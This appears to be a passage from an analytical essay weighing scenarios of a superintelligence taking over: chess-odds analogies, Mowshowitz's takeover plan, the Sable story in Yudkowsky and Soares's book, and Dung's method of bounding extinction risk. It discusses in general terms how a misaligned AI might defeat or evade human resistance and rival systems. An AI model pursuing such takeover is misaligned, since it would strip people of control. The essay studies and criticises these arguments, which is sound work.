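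So how large a disadvantage skill can overcome depends partly on whether anyone has built a system for that kind of contest. Even with such a system, there is a limit. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The published results may also overstate Leela's strength, since people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a harder game.

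If a superintelligence without a body is like a chess player missing some pieces, nobody knows how many it is missing. The humans' extra pieces also help only if they can use them well. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted in the essay about Stockfish, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player just below grandmaster level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A large army might likewise give little advantage to a government that doesn't know where to send it.

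Chess pieces also can't change sides, and both players see the whole board. The essay counts secrets, betrayal and new technology as advantages for the more intelligent side, but betrayal could hurt the system too, if one of its proxies went to the police. The amateur had to play alone. With an extra queen and a second copy of Stockfish choosing the moves, the amateur would hardly ever lose, which is why rival systems matter so much.

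### Modest stories and Sable

Mowshowitz worried that his ten-step plan had made the AI look too weak. The more reasonable a story is, the more readers assume its modest methods are all the system has, and start to imagine a film in which a brave resistance beats the machines. He thought a real superintelligence would do far worse, and wondered whether the exercise was "somewhat dishonest and rather foolish".

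He is probably right about how some readers react. But his worry also lets the storyteller count a convincing modest story as evidence and dismiss an unconvincing one because the real system would have been stronger. A sceptic can fairly ask that an unconvincing story count as some evidence against the claim. Someone who doubts that the AI could stop its rivals needs a reason to think that better technology would solve that problem, since the rivals might have the technology too.

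In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story of Sable, the AI in their 2025 book, isn't a prediction, and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few plausible choices. They think the outcome may still be easy to predict if nearly all paths lead to it. *Why did you pick this setup?* calls their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because real events would include odd details that readers would reject in fiction, as someone in 1925 might have rejected an account of social media. They also describe other ways the story could begin, including a decade in which progress stalls and a slow advance in which everything is mostly fine until things go wrong on an ordinary Tuesday.

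They write that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one. That might be true if the stories came from different people with different views about rivals and industry, but a hundred by the same two authors would share many assumptions, just as the five routes all depended on one uncertain fact.

One such assumption is that Sable has no equal. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* replies that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class when they appeared, and that a small difference can matter enormously. A nuclear chain reaction that produces 0.98 new neutrons for each old one shrinks to about a 24,000th of its original size after 500 generations, while one that produces 1.02 grows 20,000-fold. Two AI systems might likewise be close in ability until one of them crossed a threshold. The story cannot show whether AI has such a threshold,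 and so far the leading companies' models have stayed within months of one another.

The book says that "the arguments in Part I are what ultimately carry the case", and the story of Sable is in Part II. So a hole in the story would not refute the book, and readers should not find the book more convincing because the story is gripping. Some critics think Part I has the same weakness. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises it for relying on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. A restricted scenario addresses only one of the three questions that, according to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open: whether a misaligned AI would actually win. The other two are how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

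Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in a commentary on a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, suggests using both kinds of story to estimate the risk. Adding up the probabilities of the known disaster stories gives a lower bound on the risk, because there may be disaster stories nobody has thought of. Multiplying the chances that each known survival story fails gives an upper bound, because there may also be survival stories nobody has thought of.

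Cappelen and his colleagues consider four ways to survive: AI stops improving, people ban it, people align it, or people detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each had a 60 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 13 per cent. Dung thinks they partly neglect a fifth, in which many powerful systems with different aims keep one another in check. If that had a 50 per cent chance of working when everything else had failed, the risk would fall to about 6 per cent. Both bounds depend on the estimated probabilities, so a storyteller who overestimates the chance of a disaster can push the lower bound above the true risk.
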